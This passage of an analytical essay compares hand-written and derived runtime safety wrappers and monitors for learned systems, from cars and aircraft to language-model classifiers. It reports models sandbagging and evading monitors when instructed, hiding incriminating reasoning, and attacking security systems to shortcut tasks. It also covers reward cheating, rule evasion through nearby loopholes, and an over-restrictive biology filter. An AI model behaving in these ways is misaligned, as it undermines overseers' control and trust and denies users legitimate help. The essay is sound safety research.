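where v⁺ and d⁺ are the new speed and gap. Suppose the wrapper commands full braking at 15 m/s. After a tenth of a second, the model gives a speed of 14.4 m/s. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the speedometer reads 14.6. No run of the model leads to that number, so the check fails and a fallback can take over.

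*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes deriving these checks as automatic and provably correct, and extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. Platzer compares the monitors to those in Simplex, except that they are derived from the verified model and come with their own proof.

Detecting a mismatch does not always prevent a crash. If the car first brakes hard 26.25 m from the van, the check detects the wet road within a tenth of a second, but the car is already braking as hard as it can. Even then, the check records that the model was wrong, and engineers can use that record to correct the model.

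### Monitors trained to predict errors

None of these calculations helps with a network that reads speed-limit signs, and at run time the correct answer isn't available to check its reading against. Vardal and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate when the first is likely to fail.

The researchers started with a classifier that was 98 per cent accurate on 4,110 images of German speed signs. They added haze and blur, each at five strengths including none, which gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images. The classifier's accuracy was at least 70 per cent on 15 combinations, between 40 and 70 per cent on 7, and below 40 per cent on 3. They labelled each image with the accuracy band of its combination. In the best band the car could drive normally, in the middle band it would limit its top speed, and in the worst it would stop or hand over to a person. The second network learned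 to predict the label from the image alone, with 92 per cent accuracy.

For comparison, a monitor that always output "drive normally" would have been right 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also split the images at random, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both the training and the test sets, which probably made the test easier than a new road would be. Because the label describes the conditions rather than the individual sign, the monitor can warn that the classifier often fails in this much haze, but it cannot detect whether the classifier has just read a 50 as an 80.

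A warning about conditions is still useful, because a car that slows down in thick haze gets more images of each sign before it has to act. Vardal and colleagues also suggest waiting for several high-risk images before raising a warning, which would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

### Monitors learned and then verified

A monitor that passes its tests may still fail on inputs the tests left out. To rule this out, van der Maas and Junges (2025) combine learning with proof in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves at random between states that cannot be observed directly, so the monitor receives only the readings those states produce.

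In the paper's example, a car is on a dry road, on an icy road or off the road. Its sensor reads "dry" or "icy", and also reads "icy" when the car has left the road. The monitor should raise an alarm when the probability that the car is off the road exceeds 1/4. After the readings dry and icy, that probability is 1/10, so there should be no alarm. After dry, icy and icy, it is 13/22, or about 0.59, so there should be one. For sequences of up to three readings, the correct monitor raises an alarm whenever the last two were both icy.

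For larger models, nobody could work out such a rule by hand. Instead, a learning algorithm calculates the risk for selected sequences and builds a small state machine that fits the results. A verifier then searches for any sequence, up to a fixed length, that the machine would classify wrongly. If it finds one, the learner uses it to revise the machine. The process ends when the verifier proves that no such sequence exists. The largest monitors from the prototype are provably correct on 10²² sequences, far too many to test individually.

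The verification step takes a lot of computation. Van der Maas and Junges prove that it is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the models grow. Their prototype handled models with thousands of states and up to a hundred possible readings. The proof also assumes the hidden Markov model is right, including its exact probabilities.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, relax that assumption by learning the probabilities from simulated runs. One of their motivating cases is an aircraft landing near ground traffic that its cameras see imperfectly. Their model stores each probability as a range, which narrows as data accumulate. The monitor estimates risk using the values within these ranges that make the risk highest. If the true probabilities lie inside the ranges, its estimate is never lower than the one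 the exact model would give. Skurka and colleagues report better results than from monitors trained directly on the same data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to shields, learning the model used to compute them.

### Constitutional classifiers

Conversations are harder still, because whether an answer about a toxin is dangerous depends on its meaning and level of detail. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, starts with a written policy, called a constitution, that states in ordinary language what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Developers use the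 policy to generate synthetic examples of allowed and forbidden material, then train classifiers on these examples to monitor live conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the latest published version, which works in two stages. The first is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers Claude's network produces internally as it processes the text. It computes

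p = σ(W·ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of internal numbers, W and b are fitted weights, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the totals over several neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words), so that one odd token cannot make the probe label a whole exchange as harmful. The probe costs almost nothing to run because Claude has already calculated ψ.

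The probe sends any exchange it flags as suspicious to the second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model that reads both sides of the conversation. A first-stage flag only triggers this second check, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without troubling users.

Unnecessary refusals and computing costs have both fallen sharply. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reports that the new system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.05 per cent as the share of traffic that the system flagged in a shadow deployment, in which it judged real conversations without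 affecting them.

A low refusal rate is partly a choice, because developers can reach almost any rate by moving a classifier's threshold. In earlier stages of the project, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that their classifiers flagged 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Better training and design let a classifier catch more harmful material at the same refusal rate.

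In the newest learned monitor, the component assesses itself. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation straight after responding, stating whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which can also be wrong. A 1 per cent false-positive rate would be high for a system that refuses requests, but it is easier to tolerate in one that sorts conversations for review. Self-assessment also lacks the independence between component and monitor that other wrappers are designed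 to provide.

### What people still write by hand

Each of these methods still needs inputs that people write, so deriving a wrapper still depends on human judgement, although supporters sometimes suggest otherwise.

| Wrapper | What people still write | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | The specification and the abstraction | Look in operating records for events that the abstraction excludes |
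| Control barrier function | The equations of motion, α and often h | Prove that an available command always satisfies the condition |
| ModelPlex monitor | The hybrid program and the safety property | Compare the model with reality while the system runs |
| Road-sign monitor | The kinds of degradation and the accuracy bands | Move the bands and count missed and false warnings |
| Verified hidden Markov monitor | The model, the alarm threshold and the sequence length | Compare the model's probabilities with recorded journeys |
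| Constitutional classifier | The policy and the target refusal rate | Have experts read the policy, then test the classifier on new queries |

Mistakes in these inputs carry through to the wrapper. If the engineer leaves the wear rule out of the tank's specification, the algorithm will return a shield that lets the controller open the valve at 97 litres and close it a second later. The tank will not overflow, but the valve will wear out. The road-sign monitor depends just as heavily on its labels. Vardal and colleagues chose haze and blur as the dangers to simulate, set the boundaries at 70 and 40 per cent, and reduced the strongest effects after looking at the pictures. They call the labelling crucial, because different boundaries could cause more missed dangers or more false warnings.

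The best reply is that hand-written rules depend on the same judgements but leave them unstated. The formula d = vρ + v²/(2b) requires a dry, level road and a stationary obstacle, but these conditions don't appear in it. In a hybrid program, the engineer has to write them down because the proof fails without them. Colleagues can then dispute each one separately. They can test on a track whether the brakes deliver 6 m/s², but they have no obvious way to settle whether 26 m feels like enough.

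This reply is convincing for computed wrappers because a proof connects what people wrote to what the wrapper does. A reviewer who accepts the model and the specification, and trusts the software that did the calculation, has to accept the result. Training provides no such connection, so a reviewer can agree with every line of a constitution and still not know how the classifier will treat a particular question.

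Claude Fable 5 shows both the strength and the weakness of putting judgement in a written policy. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it deliberately routed almost all biology queries to a less capable model, because it considered the possible harm catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, sought comments from internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology queries triggered the switch about 85 per cent less often.

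Biologists could take part in that revision because the policy was in plain language, whereas few could have commented usefully on a classifier's weights. But the agreed text did not determine how the new classifier would behave, so Anthropic also had to test it. The company says the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, without giving a rate, so outsiders can see how much false alarms fell but not whether coverage fell too. A proof like van der Maas and Junges's would answer that question, but it would need a model of the conversations, and developers train classifiers because they have no such model.

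## The case for making the learned component itself safe

Anthropic's biology classifier has to judge what an answer could be used for, and Claude has to make much the same judgement when deciding how to reply. If a wrapper needs that much judgement, developers may do better to train the judgement into the component. People who take this view usually still want a wrapper, but only as a second line of defence. They focus mainly on alignment, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as the work of making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight.

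OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's research vice-president, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that as models do more on their own, people have to trust them more, so the company had taken care to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes changes at every stage of training, from choosing pre-training data to grading behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

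### When checking is as hard as choosing

One argument for putting the component first is that a simple monitor knows too little to judge it:

1. To decide whether an action is harmful, a monitor has to predict what the action will lead to.
2. For some actions, that prediction takes as much knowledge as choosing the action did.
3. A simple monitor contains much less knowledge than the component it checks.
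4. Therefore, a simple monitor will misjudge some of these actions, either missing harmful ones or blocking harmless ones.

How much this matters depends on how many dangerous actions fit the second premise. Driving into a stationary obstacle does not fit it. The driving network has to distinguish vans from shadows and predict where cyclists will go, but the brake monitor needs only the gap and the speed, because those two numbers are enough to predict a crash whatever the obstacle is. Enforcing file permissions is easier still, because the operating system only has to check the agent's login against a list.

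Advice is harder to check with a hand-written filter. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. A filter can search the reply for drug names, but good and bad replies both contain them. The right answer depends on the kind of tablet, the dose and the state of the person's kidneys, so a monitor that could judge the reply would need almost as much medical knowledge as it takes to write one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* makes a similar point about "poisonous", which is a single word to a person but covers a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary.

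Harm can also be easy to recognise after it happens but hard to predict from the action that leads to it. In chess, a few lines of code can identify checkmate but can't determine whether a midgame move leads to it. A monitor has to act while the state is still recoverable, so it needs a way to predict later harm from the current action. A car's monitor can use the braking formula to do this, but nobody has an equivalent for a conversation.

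Designers can sometimes make an action easier to check by having the learned component do more of the work. The Black-Box Simplex architecture does this by requiring the component to produce a complete plan that the decision module can simulate. A company could require its invoice agent to attach a purchase order and a delivery note to each payment. Checking that these match the invoice takes much less knowledge than running an accounts department, although the check is reliable only if the documents are.

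The other option is to use a more complex monitor. OpenAI runs small classifiers on its models' internal activity and passes anything suspicious to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. The company estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. The third premise doesn't apply to such a monitor, but the monitor lacks the main attraction of a hand-written wrapper, which is that a reviewer can check it line by line.

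These investigators also depend partly on evidence the component itself produces. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests the problem may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. These tests don't measure how often Astra would try to evade monitors without being told to.

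The argument therefore works against simple monitors that judge meaning, but it has little force against monitors that track distance, money or access. Theorists have proved related limits on filters that compute much less than the model they screen. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would narrow the gap in understanding without requiring a more capable monitor.

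### The nearest unblocked strategy

Even a monitor that recognises a particular bad action may only push the component towards a similar one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Let A be the set of available options and U(a) a measure of how well option a serves the system's aim. Without a rule, the system chooses

X = the option a in A with the highest U(a)

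If designers then block a set of options P that includes X, it chooses

X′ = the option a in A but outside P with the highest U(a)

The argument runs as follows:

1. The system picks the highest-scoring option that the rule leaves open.
2. X scored highly because of the same property that made it harmful.
3. The designers cannot identify every other option with that property.
4. Therefore, X′ will probably have the property too, and may be just as harmful.

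Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary AI that aims to make people happy and plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise all known drugs, so it starts to research a new one. When they penalise the AI for administering any drug by force, it considers building another machine to do it, and later paying people to do it. Arbital notes that people behave similarly when a new law bans a profitable practice, switching to one that barely complies.

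The invoice agent could run into the same problem without any bad intention. Suppose it aims to clear its queue, and a £900 invoice exceeds the £500 limit on a single payment. The nearest option the rule allows is two payments of £450, because the rule restricts only one kind of action, which has close substitutes. The daily limit is much harder to get round because it restricts the loss itself. However the agent splits its payments, no more than £2,000 a day can leave the account without a person's approval.

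Arbital concedes that the problem disappears when people can examine every option. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre has no loophole, because anyone can check the other eight squares. For more complex settings, it recommends giving the AI a list of approved kinds of action instead of a list of banned ones. The invoice agent's list of approved suppliers follows this advice. The argument therefore gives good reason to distrust lists of prohibitions, but it supports some other hand-written wrappers.

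### Whether the component needs goals

Arbital's preconditions require a search, but the search need not deliberately pursue a goal. A crude chess program might keep moving its queen to the right edge of the board because of a flaw in its calculations. If the programmer forbids that move, the same flaw may send the queen to the left edge.

This argument does not apply to a driving network that fails to recognise a stalled van, provided that developers have not trained the network against its monitor. The network isn't searching for a way past the monitor, so when the brakes come on, it does not look for another way to hit the van.

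Training searches for behaviour that earns reward, so if developers penalise a network each time the monitor fires, training favours any behaviour that earns reward without triggering the monitor, whether or not it is safe. This happens even if the network has no goals of its own. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that a behaviour people want to block probably scored highly on the system's reward, so similar behaviours may score well too. Whether the penalty makes the network safer therefore depends on the accuracy of the monitor's rule. Phan and colleagues' rover became safer when they penalised proposals that would have triggered the switch, because their rule measured stopping distance correctly. If the rule had contained gaps, the same training could have taught the rover to exploit them.

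OpenAI treats this as a practical risk. Its September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Otherwise, training could reward the model for reasoning that looks harmless, and monitors that read the reasoning would become less useful.

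An agent can also search for a way past a filter while it works. The planner described by Wan and colleagues gets bad actions through just by resubmitting proposals until one passes. A persistent agent may search more deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model often looked for another route after a restriction stopped it, and that each step in a series can look acceptable when the outcome is not.

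Developers currently train models to earn high scores, find that the models cheat, and adjust the graders to penalise the cheating. This somewhat resembles building a system to maximise something "but rule out some bad solutions", which a commenter on Arbital's page said nobody sensible would do because the approach is so clearly doomed.

Yudkowsky's example is also a problem for people who would rather train the component than wrap it. It concerns penalties inside the system's own objective, so it counts against careless training at least as much as against external wrappers. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes models that sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when penalised for cheating. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, calls the available fixes "promising but partial".

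The argument favours training only if training changes what the component tries to do, rather than adding exceptions to it. Some of the best evidence that it can comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In one test, each task began just after an automated reviewer had refused an action. The model could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry something similar or exploit a weakness to bypass the reviewer, and the last two counted as failures. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. Another test set very hard or impossible hacking tasks that the model could shortcut by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56 per cent of runs. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI designed and ran both tests, but a fall from 56 per cent to zero is hard to explain by a few added exceptions.

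### Removing a hazard before guarding against it

Safety engineers usually prefer to remove a hazard by design. If they can't, they put a guard around it, and they rely on warnings and instructions only for what remains. A factory that replaces a flammable solvent with a water-based one no longer depends on its sprinklers to stop a solvent fire. Applied to learned components, the argument is:

1. Removing a hazard is better than guarding against it.
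2. The component's dangerous behaviour is the hazard, and the wrapper is the guard.
3. Training can remove the dangerous behaviour.
4. Therefore, developers should rely on training first and the wrapper second.

The third premise is the weak one, because training usually makes dangerous behaviour rarer without eliminating it. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of requests, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the dangerous behaviour is still possible, just as Leveson's gas tank would still hold flammable gas if its wall were thicker.

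Removing the hazard more often means taking away access. An invoice agent with no connection to the payroll system cannot leak salaries, however badly it behaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. This comes closer to removing a hazard than improving the refusal rate does. But the separation depends on sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers that can fail, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break through them.

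The engineers' ranking therefore supports restricting access first. It offers much less guidance on whether training should come before monitoring, since both reduce a hazard that is still there. Developers also cannot always remove the dangerous ability, because it is often the useful one. An invoice agent that cannot make payments cannot overpay, but the company would still need someone else to pay its bills.

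### How developers ranked the layers in 2026

OpenAI's public position changed between August and September. On 18 August, a month after its agents had broken into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI listed monitoring, alignment and security as "three reinforcing safeguards" without ranking them. On 1 September, it described the safeguards that detect and contain misaligned actions as a second layer of defence. It wrote that they "cannot replace good alignment" and that it hoped future models would never trigger them.

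Two days later, the safety overview of Astra called alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". OpenAI still extended monitoring to every external use of Astra that involves tools, and said this required significant computing power.

By November, OpenAI's ranking of safeguards depended on the stage of development. During training, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment and system-level controls matter more as the model gains wider access. This seems more defensible than a fixed ranking because it ties trust in the component to the evidence about it. It also clarifies the September guidelines, in which OpenAI called better reward signals the first line of defence, according to The Indian Express. Training can act on a problem first even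 if developers rely more on other layers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers typically combine complementary layers instead of relying on one approach. It does not address the question of order.

### The reply that training offers no guarantee

Advocates of wrappers can answer that a trained component may be safer than its predecessor and still come with no guarantee. OpenAI's own publications support them. *How we measure alignment* explains that the company relies on proxies because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. Models may also recognise a test and change their behaviour. In one study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the opposite. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful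 for comparing models but do not give a dependable failure rate.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* is blunter about the flags raised on simulated tasks, arguing that results from everyday use cannot establish that a model is aligned and that OpenAI should claim only better scores on its evaluations. OpenAI's goal is a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but it acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

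The invoice agent's daily limit provides a guarantee under the conditions given earlier. Such limits cover only a small part of what a capable agent might do wrong, as defenders of training can fairly object. But where a harm can be specified with a number or a permission, developers should rely on the wrapper before training. Better training then mainly reduces how often the wrapper has to intervene.

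The case for making the component itself safe first is much stronger when the harm depends on what the output means. A monitor that judges advice is usually a trained model too, so it offers no more of a guarantee than the component does. The two can also fail together. If training produces a model that works against its overseers, a monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning loses much of its evidence when people need it most, while a spending limit does not depend on that evidence.

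## How hand-written and derived wrappers have compared in tests

Few researchers have compared hand-written and derived wrappers fairly. A fair test runs both on the same dangerous situations, sets them to the same false alarm rate, and compares the harm each fails to prevent. The rates must match because almost any monitor can prevent more harm if its designers let it raise more false alarms.

When one wrapper does better, the reason also matters. Its rule may separate safe from unsafe states more accurately. Its threshold may just suit the test, in which case engineers could fix the other wrapper by changing one number. Or it may have more information, such as a camera image when the other has only a distance reading. If a hand-written rule does worse because it lacks a sensor, that is a reason to add the sensor, but little evidence for or against training the monitor.

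### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation offers an unusually direct comparison between hand-written and derived wrappers. Airliners carry TCAS II, whose hand-written logic tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It measures the distance to the other aircraft through that aircraft's transponder and divides it by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Two aircraft that are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds. TCAS II issues an advisory if the time left falls below a threshold and the aircraft are also likely to pass too close in height. The threshold rises with altitude from 15 to 35 seconds. When it issues an advisory, TCAS II picks the direction that should leave more vertical space.

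ACAS X, its successor, uses computed logic. Engineers supply a model of how both aircraft are likely to move and a cost for each unwanted event. A near-collision costs a great deal, an alert costs a little, and reversing earlier advice costs somewhat more. Dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its end, then computes

J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of J(s′, a′)

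where J(s, a) is the expected total cost of giving advice a in state s, c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The aircraft carries the results as a table and looks up the cheapest advice. It alerts the pilot only when waiting would cost more on average. A shield plans for the worst response the environment could make, whereas this calculation weighs each response by its likelihood.

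Analysts score collision-avoidance systems with a risk ratio, the number of near-collisions with the system divided by the number without it, so the score includes any near-collisions that the system itself causes. The developers of ACAS X found that in simulated encounters it had a lower collision risk than TCAS II and issued fewer alerts, so more frequent alerts cannot explain the lower risk. Extra information cannot explain it either if both systems receive the same transponder readings. Tuning might explain part of it, because engineers adjust the penalties in ACAS X after seeing how it performs in simulation.

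Both systems protect aircraft that people fly, so comparing them provides no direct evidence about learned components. The task also suits computation well, because a few heights, speeds and times describe the danger almost completely.

### Monitors for image classifiers

Hand-written and derived wrappers can rarely be compared on image classifiers, because nobody knows how to write the hand-written one. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) that usually no other sensor or conventional program can confirm what a picture shows, so they compared three learned monitors with each other and with chance.

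One monitor reconstructed each image and raised an alarm if the result was poor. Another checked whether the activity inside the classifier stayed within the range seen in training. The last used the classifier's confidence, after an adjustment meant to make overconfident answers easier to spot. The researchers ran them on 79 test sets built from pictures of road signs and everyday objects. Some images contained snow, fog or sensor noise, some had small changes designed to fool the classifier, and some showed things the classifier had never learned to recognise.

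The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that does no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. Overall, the monitors did about as well as chance, and none was statistically better than the others. Individual results varied widely. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on road signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in thick fog, where it also raised an alarm on 93 per cent of the normal images.

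On normal images, the monitors mostly made results worse. The road-sign classifier scored 0.96 by itself and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor attached, because so many alarms cancelled correct answers.

These are old results for a small network of about 100,000 parameters, and the thresholds may explain much of the failure. Ferreira and colleagues set them using only normal images, since a designer cannot collect examples of every future problem. They say this choice "drastically" reduced performance. Vardal and colleagues, by contrast, later trained their road-sign monitor on the same kinds of haze and blur that appeared in its test, so its high accuracy may come more from that training than from a better monitor.

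The benchmark also mainly tested whether a monitor could recognise unusual images, which differs from recognising errors because a classifier may read a snowy sign correctly and misread a clear one. In their 2025 survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by whether they detect wrong predictions, while still testing them under every threat that a safety analysis identifies.

### A confidence threshold against a trained checker

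*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes nine ways to let a classifier reject an input instead of guessing, and tests seven of them. The simplest design, which is close to a hand-written baseline, rejects any answer to which the classifier gives a probability below 0.8. The researchers chose that threshold by hand after looking at their results and used it for every classifier. A second design trains a separate model, the input checker, to reject suspicious inputs before the classifier's answer can do harm.

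The clearest results come from three tasks that use tables of measurements to detect network attacks, air and oil leaks in a metro system, and software errors. The researchers left some attacks and faults out of the training data but included them in the tests. The table below shows the results for two common classifiers, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined by vote) and logistic regression (a weighted sum of the measurements). "Caught" is the percentage of the classifier's errors that the monitor rejected. "Needless" is the percentage of all inputs for which the monitor rejected a correct answer, calculated from the published rates.

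| Task and classifier | Threshold: caught | Threshold: needless | Checker: caught | Checker: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, random forest | 0.3 | 0.1 | 79 | 12 |
| Metro leaks, random forest | 0 | 0.1 | 99.8 | under 0.1 |
| Software errors, random forest | 10 | 2.3 | 70 | 2.2 |
| Network attacks, logistic regression | 93 | 39 | 21 | 17 |
| Metro leaks, logistic regression | 12 | 3.8 | 84 | under 0.1 |
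| Software errors, logistic regression | 25 | 7.4 | 38 | 1.4 |

With the random forest on software errors, the two monitors had almost the same rate of needless rejections, and the trained checker caught seven times as many errors as the threshold. On metro leaks, the checker caught far more errors with no more needless rejections, whichever classifier it protected. The exception is logistic regression on network attacks, where the threshold caught 93 per cent of errors but rejected 62 per cent of all inputs, so this row does not show which monitor would do better at an equal rate of needless rejections.

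Part of the gap arises because the threshold depends on the classifier's confidence in its answer, while the checker examines the input. On unfamiliar failures alone, the random forest's confidence was nearly always high, and the threshold rejected none of the attacks or leaks and 4 per cent of the software errors. The checker rejected 83 per cent of the attacks, 100 per cent of the leaks and 82 per cent of the software errors. Khokhar and colleagues also tested a single decision tree, which reports a probability of 1 for every answer, so no threshold could help.

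In other cases, 0.8 may have been the wrong threshold. The random forest might have done much better at 0.95, and Khokhar and colleagues conclude that designers must calibrate the threshold for each classifier. They compare single settings, so we can't tell from their results how much of the remaining gap comes from a poor threshold and how much from a poor signal. The checker's advantage also depends on its training examples resembling the failures it later has to catch.

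The two checks often caught different errors. On logistic regression's software errors, they caught 25 and 38 per cent separately, and 56 per cent when the researchers combined them by rejecting an input if either check flagged it. This implies that they overlapped on only about 7 per cent of the errors. The combination needlessly rejected 7.8 per cent of inputs, barely more than the threshold did alone. A designer who already has the hand-set rule could therefore gain a lot by adding the trained one.

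Several of the remaining designs combine whole classifiers. Voting, which rejects an answer unless enough classifiers agree on it, left the fewest errors overall. Stacking trains another model on the classifiers' answers and confidence. That model learned that a rejection often means something is wrong, so on the metro data it turned rejections into correct alarms and reached nearly perfect accuracy. This works only when there are two possible answers, because with more, a rejection doesn't show which of the other answers is right.

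### When the score hides the accidents

Guerin and colleagues used a monitor with rules they wrote by hand to show how misleading a simple count of errors can be. The monitor protected a simulated car that used a neural network to find pedestrians. It ordered a stop if the camera image had too little contrast or if a detected object appeared implausibly suddenly between frames.

The researchers ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, with added smoke, glare, rain and various camera faults. Scored image by image, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors and needlessly rejected 6.5 per cent of images. About 15 per cent of the runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor, and it prevented half of these. It also cut the car's availability, measured by how long the car kept moving, by 80 per cent.

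The two measures of false alarms differ so much because any stop ended the run. A monitor that needlessly rejects 6.5 per cent of images can easily do so at least once in 220, and a single false alarm near the start of a run loses nearly all of its driving. A wrapper that returned control to the learned component, as Neural Simplex does, would probably have lost much less driving with the same monitor, so the 80 per cent figure reflects the fallback as well as the monitor.

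In another of their experiments, a drone that had lost its position looked for a safe place to land, and a learned monitor checked each candidate site. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when the researchers scored the sites separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone came down. If the monitor rejected every good site, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was, which might be above a road.

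Even with an agreed way of counting, which monitor is better can depend on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed error. Guerin and colleagues compared two learned monitors for an image classifier under altered lighting. One used features from the classifier itself, and the other used features from a separate network. The separate network's monitor caught errors on 18.4 per cent of all images, against 7.4 per cent for the other, but it also rejected correct answers on 30.4 per cent, against 15.4. Per 100 images, it catches 11 more errors but makes 15 more needless rejections, so it is the better choice only if a missed error is at least 1.4 times as bad as a needless rejection. That is clearly the case for recognising stop signs, but perhaps not for sorting a photo album.

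### Rules for agents and laboratory robots

Researchers have compared hand-written and model-generated safety rules for language-model agents. AgentSpec is a language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event to watch for, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In tests by AgentSpec's developers, rules generated by a language model missed some hazards that hand-written rules caught.

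*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. It translates laboratories' written safety rules into checks for a robot. One rule for hydrochloric acid forbids mixing it with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. The translator records the type of hazard, the two substances, the actions covered (pouring, transferring and mixing) and the response, which is to block the action. An ordinary program then selects a matching check from a fixed library, and no language model runs while the robot works. If the robot tries to pour the acid into a container of bleach, the check stops it.

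The researchers tried several translators, including one that used text patterns people had written in advance and a language model they had fine-tuned on labelled rules. For comparison, they also used labels that people had assigned after reading each rule. They tested every version with the same library of checks on the same 100 scripted scenarios.

| Source of the translation | Unsafe scenarios caught, out of 70 | False alarms, out of 30 safe scenarios |
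|---|---|---|
| Hand-written text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 41 | 7 |
| People's labels for each rule | 54 | 4 |

Only the translation changed, so better rules must explain the differences. The people who labelled each rule did best on both counts, which favours careful human work over either kind of automation. But it was slow, since five reviewers checked every label. A laboratory with two hundred rules might reasonably do the same, but a company with a hundred thousand pages of procedures could not.

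The fine-tuned model's lead over the text patterns is less certain, because it amounts to seven unsafe scenarios and two false alarms, a difference that chance could produce. A harder test, in which the researchers kept one whole source of rules out of training at a time, gave a similar result. A version that combined the model with text patterns for chemical names caught 58 per cent of unsafe scenarios, against 47 per cent for patterns alone. All versions missed the same 16 scenarios because the library had no suitable check for them, such as one for reactions that give off heat. Seven scenarios counted as caught even with no guard running, so some successes may not be due to the wrapper.

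LabGuard's headline result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent. Both figures come from guarded robots, so the fall does not measure the effect of adding a guard. The first figure uses translations from the language model before fine-tuning, and the second uses the full system. The hand-written patterns gave 34.2 per cent, which is lower than the untuned model but about 10 percentage points higher than the full system. The full system also had fewer needless interventions than the hand-written patterns, at 6.2 per cent compared with 8.3.

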